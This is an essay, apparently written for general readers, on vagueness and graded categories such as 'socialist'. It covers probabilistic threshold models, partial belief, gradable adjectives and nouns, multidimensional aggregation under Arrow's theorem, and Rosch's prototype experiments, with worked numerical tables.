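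He also wrote that he had been wrong to open with fuzzy truth values, most formal versions of which he considers "pretty useless". His main point was that people should reason in terms of models of the world, and that it is then hard to avoid calling some models truer than others. This differs from saying that "politician 50 is a socialist" is half true, because a spherical model of the Earth has an error measurable in kilometres and politician 50's support for the hundred measures provides no similar quantity.

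Wentworth's proposal therefore still works mathematically, but it stretches the idea of uncertainty. Ngo asked him what would settle the doubt that remains once someone knows every physical fact, and Wentworth agreed that nothing would. A credence that no possible evidence could change behaves like Dora's 0.5, even if we write it the same way as Emil's.

### Uncertain thresholds

The linguist Daniel Lassiter and the psychologist Noah Goodman developed a precise version of the probabilistic approach. In their model, a person is tall if his height exceeds a threshold, and listeners are unsure where the threshold is. The probability that "tall" applies to someone of a given height is the probability that the threshold lies below that height. As height increases, this probability rises smoothly from 0 to 1, much as a degree of truth would.

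Suppose a listener thinks that the threshold for men is equally likely to be 178 or 183 centimetres. She has not met Tom, and thinks he is 175 centimetres tall with probability 0.3, 180 with probability 0.4, and 185 with probability 0.3.

| Tom's height | Probability of this height | Tall if the threshold is 178? | Tall if the threshold is 183? | Probability that "tall" applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
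| 175 cm | 0.3 | no | no | 0 |
| 180 cm | 0.4 | yes | no | 0.5 |
| 185 cm | 0.3 | yes | yes | 1 |

Before she learns anything, her credence that Tom is tall is 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5. If she measures him and finds that he is 180 centimetres tall, her credence is still 0.5, but all of her doubt is now about the threshold.

If instead a reliable friend tells her that Tom is tall, she can rule out every combination in which his height is below the threshold. Three remain: 180 with the lower threshold (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), and 185 with either threshold (0.15 each). After she rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, her credence that Tom is 185 centimetres tall rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and her credence in the lower threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so she has learned about both Tom's height and how her friend uses "tall". Lassiter and Goodman's full model also includes the assumption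 that speakers try to be informative. This makes very low thresholds less likely, because "tall" would convey almost no information if it applied to nearly everyone.

This differs from epistemicism because the threshold need not be a hidden fact about English. Lassiter, in *Vagueness, Interpretation, and Probabilistic Belief*, holds that we can make sense of vagueness only by looking closely at how speakers interpret each other in concrete situations. Lawry notes that no central authority decides where vague words stop applying. People learn these words from how others have used them, so some uncertainty about meaning is inevitable.

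But Lawry thinks that a borderline case need not involve any uncertainty. If a witness in court calls a suspect short, her statement is clearly true at some heights and perjury at others. At heights in between, it is not clearly true, but she can say it without committing perjury. Someone who knows both the suspect's height and these conventions can be certain that he is a borderline case. Lawry therefore uses two numbers, the probability that a statement is clearly true and the probability that it is at least not clearly false. For Dora these are 0 and 1, if politician 50 is definitely borderline. For Emil both are 0.5. Lawry defines a statement's degree of truth as the midpoint of the two numbers, which is 0.5 for both Dora and Emil. So probability can express the difference between them, but only if statements can have a third status besides true and false.

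### Beliefs that don't multiply

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer argued that Dora and Emil have different kinds of belief. In his example, as Wright presents it, a man loses his hairs one by one and gains a little fat with each one lost, until he is borderline bald and borderline fat. An observer who has no scales and cannot count his hairs gives a credence of 0.6 each to "he weighs more than 220 pounds" (100 kilograms) and "he has fewer than 7,000 hairs". If the two are independent, her credence that both are true should be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so she should doubt that both are true even though she thinks each is probably true. But if she hesitantly accepts that he is fat and that he is bald, it seems reasonable for her to accept, just as hesitantly, that he is both. Schiffer calls this hesitant acceptance vagueness-related partial belief.

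In *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, MacFarlane finds the distinction compelling and thinks it poses a problem for epistemicists, who hold that borderline cases are a matter of ignorance. If they are right, our degrees of belief that Harry is bald, that he is thin and that he is nice should multiply, as Edgington's verities did for Danny.

A defender of probability can reply that the doubts may not be independent. The observer may be unsure how strictly people are using words today, which would affect "fat" and "bald" alike. If both words apply under the most lenient 60% of possible standards, then "fat and bald" also gets 0.6. Lawry obtains a similar result when the only uncertainty is about how vague the language is. This reply accounts for Schiffer's example, but a single standard is unlikely to govern words as unrelated as "bald" and "nice".

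Schiffer's own rules have problems too. For purely vague beliefs he uses the smaller-of-the-two rule for "and", so the objection about politicians 40 and 50 applies to him as well. The problems are worse when vagueness is mixed with ordinary uncertainty. In MacFarlane's example, John is unsure how many hairs Frank has and how tall Mary is, and would find some of the possible answers borderline. Schiffer divides John's belief about each statement into four parts that must add up to 1. To find the values for "Frank is bald and Mary is tall", he multiplies the ordinary beliefs in favour and takes the smaller of the vague ones, with corresponding rules for the beliefs against.

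| | Ordinary belief for | Ordinary belief against | Vague belief for | Vague belief against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank is bald | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Mary is tall | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

The last row should also add up to 1. MacFarlane concludes that Schiffer has only hinted at the rules that are supposed to distinguish the two kinds of belief.

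Schiffer also wanted to define borderline cases in terms of these beliefs. Wright objects that a neurological disorder could in principle give someone the same attitude to "it will snow tomorrow", which is not a borderline case of anything. If Schiffer adds that the concept itself must produce the attitude, then the belief can't explain vagueness, because vagueness is what explains the belief.

### Belief as expected truth

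N. J. J. Smith, whose theory of degrees of truth came up earlier, thinks that there is only one kind of degree of belief. It is the degree of truth that a person should expect a statement to have, averaged over the ways the world might be:

degree of belief in S = P(w₁) × S(w₁) + … + P(wₙ) × S(wₙ)

Here P(w₁) is the probability the person gives to the first possible world, and S(w₁) is how true the statement would be in it. Suppose a voter thinks a politician is number 60 with probability 0.8 and number 30 with probability 0.2. On the scale of hundredths used earlier, "he is a socialist" is true to degree 0.6 in the first world and 0.3 in the second, so her degree of belief should be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. The formula gives an ordinary probability when nothing is vague, because each S(w) is then 1 or 0, and it gives the degree of truth when nothing is uncertain, because only one world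 is left.

Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, objects that Smith's formula leaves no room for disagreement between people who know the same facts. Bob and Cam both know exactly how tall Tek is, but Bob is a little readier to call him tall. The formula gives them the same degree of belief that Tek is tall, because it uses the actual degree of truth and not their opinions of it.

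Smith's main argument for a single number is that people act in only one way at a time. Someone who half believes that a barking dog is dangerous can't both back away slowly and run off screaming. But different actions can be rational given the same number. Keefe adapts an example from Edgington in which a person wants coffee but has no desire for something halfway between coffee and tea. She may sensibly choose a sealed cup that is equally likely to hold pure coffee or pure tea over a cup that certainly holds such a mixture, even though "This is coffee" has an expected truth of 0.5 for each. One could reply that she really wants something that is definitely coffee, but Keefe doubts that this reply covers every case. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) makes a similar objection, using two rational people who share the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief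 but make different decisions.

A natural remedy is to stop averaging. In "Fuzzy Epistemicism" (2010), MacFarlane combined the ideas that statements can have degrees of truth and that people can be ignorant of those degrees. On this view, Dora is certain that the degree is 0.5, while Emil divides his confidence between degrees 1 and 0. Bob and Cam can differ because each has his own opinion of how true "Tek is tall" is. This describes all four better than a single number does, but the earlier objection that usage does not seem to fix exact degrees of truth still applies.

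### Betting on a vague word

The classical way to measure credence is to offer a bet. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses one that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 and who cares only about the expected payoff should pay up to 70p for it. But a bet that politician 50 is a socialist might never pay out, because the two sides can agree on all the facts and still disagree about who won. Smith concludes that nobody should bet on a vague statement. He also describes bets that pay in proportion to how true the statement is, but Keefe considers them unworkable, since nobody could settle how much to pay.

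Forecasters avoid the problem by attaching a resolution rule to each question, which defines in advance what will count as a yes. "Will the next party leader be a socialist?" might become "Will the next party leader support at least 50 of the hundred measures?" Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.3 to the leader supporting 45 measures, 0.5 to 55, and 0.2 to 65. Her forecast is then 1 with a threshold of 40, 0.7 with a threshold of 50, and 0.2 with a threshold of 60.

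The rule lets people settle bets and score forecasts against what happened. It also separates disagreements about the leader from disagreements about the word, since two forecasters who use the same threshold but give different probabilities must expect different things of the leader. However, the forecast no longer answers the original question. A reader who sees "70% chance of a socialist leader" in a headline learns little without knowing the rule, and a leader who supports 49 measures counts as not socialist, although she hardly differs from one who supports 50.

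A question writer can recover some of what the rule discards by asking about several thresholds or directly for the number of measures. Payments in proportion to that number would be easy to settle, but they would reward knowledge of the leader's policies, not of whether she is a socialist. One could also average the three forecasts, assuming each threshold is an equally likely meaning of "socialist". That gives (1 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.63, as the uncertain-threshold model would predict. This average comes closest to answering the question people asked, but no election result could show whether 0.63 was a good forecast.

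## Gradable words and categories with several dimensions

"Ana is more socialist than Ben" is ordinary English, and someone who says it seems to place both politicians on a scale. Borderline cases alone cannot show that "socialist" has a scale, but comparisons like this one might be able to, depending on what "more" compares, which varies from sentence to sentence.

### Heights and thresholds

On the standard analysis in linguistics, an adjective such as "tall" links each person to a point on a scale, in this case a height. "Taller" compares two of these points, and plain "tall" compares one of them with a threshold:

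- "Tom is taller than Emil" is true if Tom's height is greater than Emil's.
- "Tom is tall" is true if Tom's height is greater than the threshold that the context sets.

The comparative doesn't involve the threshold, so "Tom is taller than Emil" doesn't tell us whether either of them is tall. No word in "Tom is tall" stands for the threshold, so the linguists Kennedy and McNally (2005) assume that an unpronounced element in the sentence introduces it (*Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*). They note that in Mandarin the plain form of an adjective carries an audible marker.

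The threshold depends partly on what speakers are comparing. Kennedy and McNally use the example of NASA's Mars Pathfinder, which was cheap for a space mission. "The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive" is therefore false in a conversation about space missions, but true in one about things called "Pathfinder", such as compasses and mountain bikes. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara thought that vagueness also depends on people's interests, and *Marginality scales for gradable adjectives* (Dinis and Jacinto, 2026) cites her view in support of a new account of vague adjectives.

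A rival analysis derives "taller" from "tall" rather than the reverse. In Hans Kamp's version, Tom is at least as tall as Emil if every acceptable way of making "tall" precise that counts Emil as tall also counts Tom as tall. Supervaluationists use these same acceptable ways of making a word precise. The two analyses give the same results about who is taller than whom, but they give different results when a word has several dimensions.

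### "Tall", "full" and "bent"

Some gradable adjectives depend much less on context. A rod is bent if it has any bend, and a glass is full only if nothing more will fit in it. Kennedy and McNally call such adjectives absolute, because their threshold is at one end of the scale, the bottom for "bent" and the top for "full". They call "tall" and "expensive" relative, because their threshold depends on context.

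The difference affects what follows from a comparison. One rod can be longer than another without either being long. But if the floor is wetter than the countertop, the floor is wet, and if the floor is drier than the countertop, the countertop is not dry. The difference also affects which modifiers sound natural. We can call a glass half full or completely full, but it sounds odd to call a person half tall or completely tall.

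People call a large theatre empty when a few seats are taken. Kennedy and McNally think this is loose talk, strictly false but close enough to the truth for the purpose. They point out that if someone offers to replace your empty glass, objecting that it still has a few drops in it works as a joke only because "your glass is empty" was strictly false. Other linguists think words like "full" are sometimes truly vague. For example, people may call a restaurant "full" when it is just fuller than usual for a Tuesday.

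"Socialist" behaves like "tall" when it describes politicians. In the line of 101 politicians, number 3 is more socialist than number 2, but it doesn't follow that number 3 is socialist. When the word describes economies, however, "fully socialist" and "half-socialist" both sound natural, perhaps because an economy consists of firms and the state could own all of them. Kennedy and McNally allow for this difference because they classify adjectives only as used in a particular sense, and one adjective can have more than one kind of scale.

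### Big idiots and big crowds

The voters in the original dispute were arguing about whether Ana is *a* socialist, so they were using "socialist" as a noun. "Very" can't directly modify a noun, so Ana can be "very socialist" or "very much a socialist", but not "very a socialist". This doesn't show that the noun lacks a scale, because "very" combines only with gradable adjectives and couldn't modify the noun even if it had one.

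In *Degree Modification of Gradable Nouns* (2009), the linguist Marcin Morzycki examines phrases like "big idiot", which usually means someone very idiotic rather than someone large. He argues that this is a separate meaning of the phrase, not a vague use of "big". "Gladys isn't very big, but she is a very big stamp-collector" is consistent, whereas "this chair isn't very big, but it is a very big chair" is a contradiction. The meaning also follows grammatical rules that a loose metaphor would not explain. It disappears when "big" follows the noun, so "that stamp-collector is big" can only be about her size. It is possible with "enormous" and "colossal" but not with "tiny". Invented adjectives follow the same pattern, so a "King Kong-scale idiot" is very idiotic, but a "Chihuahua-scale idiot" is hardly someone slightly idiotic.

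Morzycki concludes that "idiot" works like "tall" and links each person to a degree of idiocy. He thinks only a minority of nouns do this. "Heap" and "crowd" are vague but don't, since a big crowd is just a crowd with a lot of people in it. Following Kamp, he explains that most nouns have several criteria. Each criterion may have borderline cases, which makes the noun vague, but if the criteria are equally important, none of them can provide the noun's scale.

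De Vries (2018), in *Gradable nouns as concepts without prototypes*, adds that nouns such as "nerd", "genius" and "sports fan" have no upper limit, like "tall". We can always imagine a greater genius. She links this to the lack of a best possible example, since even Einstein isn't the greatest genius imaginable. Other linguists doubt that nouns have scales at all. They think phrases like "big idiot" only look like degree constructions, and depend instead on value judgments or on whether the noun truly applies.

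"Socialist" is a hard case for these tests. "A big socialist" is possible in casual speech, but it could mean a committed socialist, a large one or an important one, as in "the big political figures of the 20th century". "More of a" works better. Morzycki accepts "Gladys is less of a smoker than Clyde", and "Ana is more of a socialist than Ben" sounds just as natural. Yet "socialist" has several criteria, which by Kamp's reasoning should leave it without a scale. Anyone who ranks Ana above Ben has presumably either chosen one criterion or combined several.

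### More a linguist than a philosopher

"Ana is more a socialist than a liberal" compares two labels for one person. In *Metalinguistic Comparison in an Alternative Semantics for Imprecision* (2011), Morzycki lists several ways such sentences differ from ordinary comparatives. One can say that George is "more dumb than crazy", but not that he is "dumber than crazy". Such sentences also work with words that aren't gradable, such as "financial". Someone's problems can be described as "more financial than legal", but not as "more financial than Clarence's".

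Linguists call these comparatives metalinguistic because they seem to be about which description is better to use, but it is hard to say what "better" means here. Morzycki proposes that the sentences compare precision, so "George is more dumb than crazy" means that "George is dumb" is closer to the truth than "George is crazy". "Better" does not mean more polite, since, as he notes, "she passed away" is more appropriate at a funeral than "she croaked", but "she more passed away than croaked" makes no sense.

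The philosophers Rudolph and Kocurek (2020), in *Comparing conventions*, object that this account wrongly predicts that some odd sentences are acceptable. If Herman is six foot two, "six foot three" is closer to the truth than "six foot five", yet it would be odd to call him "more six-foot-three than six-foot-five". They also reject the idea that such sentences compare degrees of belief. If Al writes mostly about linguistics but has a doctorate in philosophy and a job in a philosophy department, she may well be more a linguist than a philosopher, but it isn't more likely that she is a linguist. One can even say that Al definitely isn't wise but is more wise than clever.

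Rudolph and Kocurek's own view is that sentences such as "Ana is more a socialist than a liberal" express how committed a speaker is to different ways of using words. *Metalinguistic gradability* (Rudolph and Kocurek 2024) extends this view to phrases such as "very much a linguist" and "sorta a linguist". Suppose a voter ranks three ways of using "socialist" and "liberal". On the one she likes best, Ana is neither. On the second, Ana is a socialist but not a liberal, and on the third, she is a liberal but not a socialist. The rule, as Kocurek restates it in his *Supplement to "Metalinguistic Gradability"*, is roughly that Ana is "more a socialist than a liberal" if some way of using the words that makes her only a socialist ranks above every way that makes her only a liberal. The voter's ranking meets this condition, so she can consistently deny that Ana is a socialist and still say that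 Ana is more a socialist than a liberal.

The sentence expresses the voter's ranking but does not describe it. Ana would not have been any more liberal if the voter had preferred other ways of speaking. Some people may have no ranking to express. According to Rudolph and Kocurek, it seems coherent to deny that Al is more wise than tall, that he is more tall than wise, and that he is as much one as the other.

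If they are right, "more a socialist than a liberal" is poor evidence that socialism comes in degrees. The same construction works with "financial", which has no ordinary comparative. And two voters who agree on every detail of Ana's programme could still disagree about whether she is "more a socialist than a liberal".

### What the tests say about "socialist" and "thinks"

The table applies the tests to both words. "Thinks" is a verb, so the tests have to take a slightly different form.

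| Test | "socialist" (adjective) | "socialist" (noun) | "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "very" | very socialist | only "very much a socialist" | no |
| comparing two individuals | more socialist than Ben | more of a socialist than Ben | thinks more than Ben |
| comparing two labels | more socialist than liberal | more a socialist than a liberal | calculates more than it thinks |
| "big" | does not apply | a big socialist, with several meanings | does not apply |

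Verbs usually leave open what "more" measures. Kennedy and McNally show this with adjectives formed from verbs. A "much admired" statesman probably has many admirers, people have talked about a "much talked about" programme on many occasions, and a "much despised" neighbour may have only one enemy, who despises him intensely. "Dora thinks more than Emil" can likewise mean that she spends more time thinking or that she does it more often. It might also mean that her thinking is better, although speakers would usually say "thinks more clearly" instead.

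None of these readings quite fits the dispute about the chatbot. If it takes ten minutes over a puzzle that a person solves in one, it thinks more in the sense of amount, but only if it thinks at all, which is what the two colleagues disagreed about. Measuring the time or frequency of thinking doesn't show whether something can be partly a thinker. The quality reading comes closer, but good and bad thinking could both be thinking in the full sense. "It calculates more than it thinks" is ambiguous too. It could describe how the machine divides its time, or it could be a metalinguistic comparison, meaning that "calculates" is the better word.

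### Words and properties

The phrase "more socialist" is poor evidence that being a socialist is a matter of degree. "Ana is socialist" and "Ana is a socialist" describe her in nearly the same way, but "very" can be added only to the first. If grammar showed directly whether a property had degrees, the property would have them in the first sentence and perhaps lack them in the second.

Scales in grammar can also differ from scales in the world. Age starts at zero, but nobody says "completely young", and Kennedy and McNally take this as evidence that the scale for "old" and "young" has no minimum. They may be right about the words, but that is a poor reason to doubt that people have a first moment of life. They also note that many linguists regard "dead" as ungradable, even though "half dead" is good English. Doctors don't use either fact to determine whether someone has died.

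Speakers probably wouldn't keep using "more socialist" if politicians never differed in any relevant way, so the comparative is weak evidence that speakers are keeping track of some differences. But it doesn't identify those differences or show that they form one scale. The same caution applies to "more conscious than".

### Several scales for one word

If "socialist" depends on several policies, the standard analysis needs another step to combine Ana's and Ben's positions on each policy into an overall order of how socialist they are. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, call a rule for doing this an aggregation function. They discuss "healthy", which depends on the heart, the bones and much else, and mention "democratic" and, more tentatively, "conscious". Their account covers only adjectives, so it applies more directly to "more socialist" than to "a socialist".

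One could deny that any such rule is needed. Kennedy has suggested that "large" is ambiguous when applied to a city and can mean either having many people or covering a lot of ground. "Socialist" might similarly have three separate meanings, one for each policy. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply that people can also call a city large based on its population and area together. Likewise, a voter who cares about ownership, redistribution and worker control together is asking a single question about Ana.

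They compare the problem to an election in which each policy is a voter who ranks the politicians, and the task is to turn the rankings into one. The table repeats the earlier scores and adds two ways of combining them.

| | Public ownership | Redistribution | Worker control | Total | Average with ownership counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 6.75 |
| Ben | 4 | 9 | 5 | 18 | 5.5 |
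| Cara | 5 | 4 | 9 | 18 | 5.75 |

Perhaps the simplest idea is to call one politician more socialist than another if she scores higher on most of the policies. Ben is then more socialist than Ana, because he scores higher on redistribution and worker control. Ana is more socialist than Cara, because she scores higher on ownership and redistribution. But Cara is more socialist than Ben, because she scores higher on ownership and worker control, so the ranking is circular. In voting theory, this is called Condorcet's paradox. A few philosophers, including Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, accept circular rankings for "better than". Most think that no real comparative can be circular, and that if Ben is more socialist than Ana and Ana is more socialist than Cara, then Ben must be more socialist than Cara.

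Majority comparison ignores the size of each lead. Ana is five points ahead of Ben on ownership, while he is four points ahead of her on redistribution and one point ahead on worker control. Adding up the scores takes the size of these leads into account and gives all three politicians a total of 18. This removes the circle, but it is doubtful that the three are exactly equally socialist. If they were, one more point for Ana on ownership would make her more socialist than the other two, but a voter who couldn't decide between them before would probably still be undecided.

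Adding the scores also treats the three policies as equally important. If ownership counts twice, Ana comes first, followed by Cara and then Ben. Ben comes first if redistribution counts twice, and Cara comes first if worker control does. The choice of scale can have the same effect. Scoring ownership out of 20 instead of 10 would double Ana's 9 to 18, and anyone who added up the raw scores would be giving ownership double weight without having decided to.

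### Why there is no neutral rule

A better rule might avoid both the circle and the weights. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is impossible under certain conditions. D’Ambrosio and Hedden adapt his theorem to words with several dimensions. Suppose that a rule may use only the order of the candidates on each dimension, not the size of the gaps between them. We might then want it to meet these conditions:

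- It ranks all the candidates, without gaps or circles, whatever their order on each dimension.
- If one candidate is higher than another on every dimension, she is higher overall.
- The overall order of two candidates depends only on how those two stand on the dimensions.
- No single dimension always decides the overall order whenever two candidates differ on it.

If there are at least three candidates and more than one dimension, no rule meets all of these conditions. If all the conditions applied to "healthy", nobody could be healthier than anyone else overall, only in some respect. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible because people use such words without apparent trouble. At least one condition must therefore be wrong for most of these words, and they suspect it is often the ban on using more than the order in which each dimension ranks the candidates.

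If the rule can use the size of the gaps between scores, and compare gaps on different dimensions, it can rank people by weighted totals. But this allows too many rules, because Arrow's conditions don't fix the weights or even require addition. If every score has a meaningful zero and none is negative, we could multiply the scores instead. Ana, Ben and Cara would tie again, since each has the same three scores in a different order, and 9 × 5 × 4 = 180. A politician who scored 6 on every dimension would tie with them at 18 if we added the scores, but would beat them with 216 if we multiplied. Multiplication rewards balance, and nothing in ordinary English seems to settle whether balance makes someone more of a socialist.

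The linguist Galit Sassoon has proposed rules that need no weights. Each dimension has its own threshold, and words differ in how many thresholds a thing must meet for the word to apply. According to D'Ambrosio and Hedden, her view is that a healthy person meets all of them, a sick person meets at least one, and an intelligent person meets enough of them. If the threshold for each policy is 5, Ana, Ben and Cara each meet two of the three thresholds. None of them is a socialist if "socialist" works like "healthy", and all of them are if it works like "sick".

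Sassoon tentatively extends these rules to comparatives, where they are less convincing. Suppose "more socialist" means meeting more thresholds, each threshold is 8, and a fourth politician, Finn, scores 8, 4 and 3. Ana and Finn each meet only the ownership threshold, so the rule makes them equally socialist, even though Ana scores higher on all three policies. D'Ambrosio and Hedden regard this kind of result as a serious objection.

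### Vague comparisons

On D'Ambrosio and Hedden's own account, a comparative is vague if more than one aggregation function is acceptable in the context. So "healthier than" can be vague, unlike "taller than". They imagine comparing Bill, who has excellent bones and muscles but a mediocre heart, with a long series of possible versions of Suzy. In every version, her bones and muscles are somewhat worse than his. Her heart is worse than his in the first version and slightly better in each later one, until it is far better than his. The first Suzy is not as healthy as Bill and the last one is, but no small improvement seems to make the difference. This sorites paradox is about a comparison and does not involve a threshold for plain "healthy".

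They call a comparison determinately true if it is true on every acceptable rule. Suppose voters agree only to use weighted totals and to count ownership at least twice as much as either of the other policies. Ana is then determinately the most socialist of the three, because she has the highest total on every such weighting. Neither Ben nor Cara is determinately more socialist than the other, because Cara leads by 23 to 22 with weights of 2, 1 and 1, but Ben leads by 39 to 37 with weights of 4, 2 and 1.

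Kamp's analysis implies that neither Ben nor Cara is at least as socialist as the other, because some acceptable ways of making the word precise count Ben as a socialist but not Cara, and others do the reverse. The ordering then has a gap. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards saying that one of them is at least as socialist as the other, although it is indeterminate which. This keeps the ordering complete, but it means accepting the same sort of claim as the supervaluationist's, that there is a last socialist although no particular person is the last one. On either view, a voter who knows all the scores and the meaning of "socialist" still cannot work out whether to put Ben or Cara first. "More or less socialist" can therefore be meaningful without yielding a single ordering.

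### Doing without a single ordering

One reply is to accept a partial ordering, which ranks one politician above another only if she scores at least as high on every policy and higher on at least one. This puts Ana above Finn but leaves the other five pairs among the four politicians unranked. The ordering works for the line of 101 politicians, but in most other cases it leaves too many pairs unranked. For example, someone with a slightly weaker heart than her neighbour could not be healthier than him, even if she were far better off in every other respect. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that ordinary comparatives fail to rank things this often.

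People can also agree on weights, as the makers of democracy indices have to. This produces a complete ranking, and others can check the arithmetic. But the ranking depends on the agreed weights as well as the politicians' scores, so someone who prefers different weights can reject it without disputing any of the scores. Using a range of weights, as in the last example, requires a weaker assumption and may still be enough to rank some pairs of politicians.

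Weighting dimensions also requires scores that can be meaningfully combined. A researcher might know what percentage of the economy each politician wants the state to own, but only how the politicians rank in their enthusiasm for worker control. Several theorems suggest that dimensions measured in such different ways can't be combined. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024), by the philosophers Brian Hedden and Jacob Nebel, argues that this result depends on an overly restrictive view of measurement, and that a more flexible view allows many ways to combine them. If they are right, the researcher can combine the two dimensions but still has to choose how.

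The remaining option is to report all of the scores, so that Ana's result is "9, 5 and 4". This profile keeps every score and needs no weights, but it doesn't establish who is more socialist. It is therefore little help to someone who has to choose one name for a headline or decide which politicians to admit to a socialist group in parliament. A voter who cares mainly about redistribution, though, will find the profiles more useful than a ranking with Ana at the top, because she can see from them that Ben is the candidate for her.

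## Family resemblance, prototypes and category membership

On what psychologists call the classical view, every category is defined by a list of conditions that are each necessary for membership and together sufficient for it. An even number, for example, must be a whole number and must be divisible by two, and anything that meets both conditions is an even number. A category defined this way has no partial members. If "socialist" had such a definition, voters would not have to weigh policies against one another to decide who is a socialist.

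The psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose experiments in the 1970s did much to discredit the classical view, called such categories "Aristotelian". In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she complained that many traditions in philosophy, psychology, linguistics and anthropology treated all categories as Aristotelian. The classical view is partly a reconstruction, though. Smith and Medin (1981) assembled its assumptions from work in linguistics and from experiments on how people learn concepts, and admitted that they were less sure they had been faithful to the spirit of those works.

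### Wittgenstein's games

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Many have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it is also playing a game. Patience has only one player. Chess and tennis both take skill, but very different kinds, and some children's games take hardly any. Wittgenstein concluded that games resemble one another as relatives do. Two sisters may have the same nose and two cousins the same way of walking, even if the whole family has no trait in common.

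In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) illustrate family resemblance with four items that have the features AB, BC, CD and DE, respectively. Each item shares a feature with at least one other, but no feature belongs to all four.

A category whose members have no feature in common can still have an exact boundary and no degrees of membership. Suppose a party defines a socialist as anyone who scores at least 5 on at least two of the three policies. Ana qualifies through ownership and redistribution, Ben through redistribution and worker control, and Cara through ownership and worker control. No policy is common to all three, yet each is a socialist under this definition, and none is more of a member than the others. "Tall", by contrast, is vague even though all tall people share the feature of being well above average height.

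The rule "at least 5 on at least two of the three policies" is itself a necessary and sufficient condition, as a defender of the classical view could point out. Wittgenstein's argument therefore counts only against definitions that list features every member must have. Rosch and Mervis concede that an ingenious philosopher or psychologist can always invent a defining feature for a category, but they doubt that ordinary speakers rely on one.

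### Resemblance as a score

Prototype theory treats family resemblance as a quantity. It holds that people represent a category by what is typical of its members. In *Concepts and Natural Language*, Hampton takes a prototype to be a list of features that people mention when asked about a category, such as "flies" and "has feathers" for birds, rather than a single best example. He notes that some concepts have no good examples at all, jokingly suggesting "cool university professors".

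In a simple version of the theory, each feature has a weight, and an item's similarity to the prototype is the sum of the weights of the features it has:

similarity = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + … + wₙ × fₙ

Here w₁ is the weight of the first feature, and f₁ is 1 if the item has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The item belongs to the category if its similarity is above a threshold.

Rosch and Mervis weighted each feature by the number of category members that have it. The table shows these counts for four features across five vehicles.

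| | Has wheels | Has an engine | Uses roads | Carries people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Train | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Motorboat | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Sledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Three of the five have wheels, so wheels are worth 3 points, and so on. All five carry people, but that feature doesn't define vehicles, because a hammock has it too. The scores happen to put the five in the same order as the ratings Rosch collected for cars, trains, bicycles, boats and sledges. But the score depends heavily on which features are on the list. A lift has an engine and carries people, so it gets 8 points, as many as the motorboat. Rosch's raters placed it last of the twenty vehicles that she and Mervis used, presumably because it only moves within a building.

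With a threshold of 7, the car, train, bicycle and motorboat are vehicles and the sledge is not. Membership is still binary, even though the scores are graded, because every item is either above 7 or not. Prototype theory therefore makes membership graded only with a further assumption, for example that the threshold is unclear or moves.

### How good an example is a tomato?

Rosch asked 209 students to rate how well items fitted their idea of a category, from 1 (very well) to 7 (very poorly). They rated between 50 and 60 items in each of ten categories, including fruit, furniture, vehicles and sport. The students found the task meaningful and largely agreed in their ratings. When Rosch divided them at random into two halves, the average ratings of each half correlated at 0.97 or higher, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the top item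 a 1.

Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, repeated the exercise with 100 other students. For the ten categories both studies covered, their averages correlated with Rosch's at 0.887. As examples of fruit, oranges averaged 1.14 and apples 1.18, while tomatoes and avocados both averaged 5.28.

These ratings are reliable, but it is less clear what they measure. Rosch told the students that some reds are redder than others and that other kinds of categories work the same way, which is close to what a sceptic would want her to prove. She also told them that a 7 could mean either a very poor example or something that "is not a member at all". Uyeda and Mandler used similar instructions. Their average of 5.28 for the tomato may therefore combine answers from people who consider it an unusual fruit and people who don't think it is a fruit.

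Rosch and Mervis wanted to know why people rate some items as more typical of a category than others. They chose 120 items, twenty from each of six categories, and asked 400 students to list the items' features. Each student was given six items and had a minute and a half for each, so twenty students described every item. Rosch and Mervis then calculated each item's family resemblance score, as in the table above, and compared it with the item's typicality. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The correlations hardly changed when they used the logarithm of each weight, which makes very common features count for less.

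Four of the six categories had one feature that belonged to all twenty members, and the other two had none. The shared features were often useless as definitions. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread. Yet people who heard about the experiment usually insisted there must be many common features. Rosch and Mervis suggest this is because people think of the most typical members first. The five most typical vehicles had 36 features in common, and the five least typical had two. For clothing, the figures were 21 and zero.

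Rosch and Mervis measured how typical items are, while McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked directly about membership. Thirty Princeton students gave yes-or-no answers for 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", and did so again a few weeks later. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. Nearly everyone in the first group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. For items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another, and many changed their answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets with no clear boundaries.

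### Some even numbers are better examples than others

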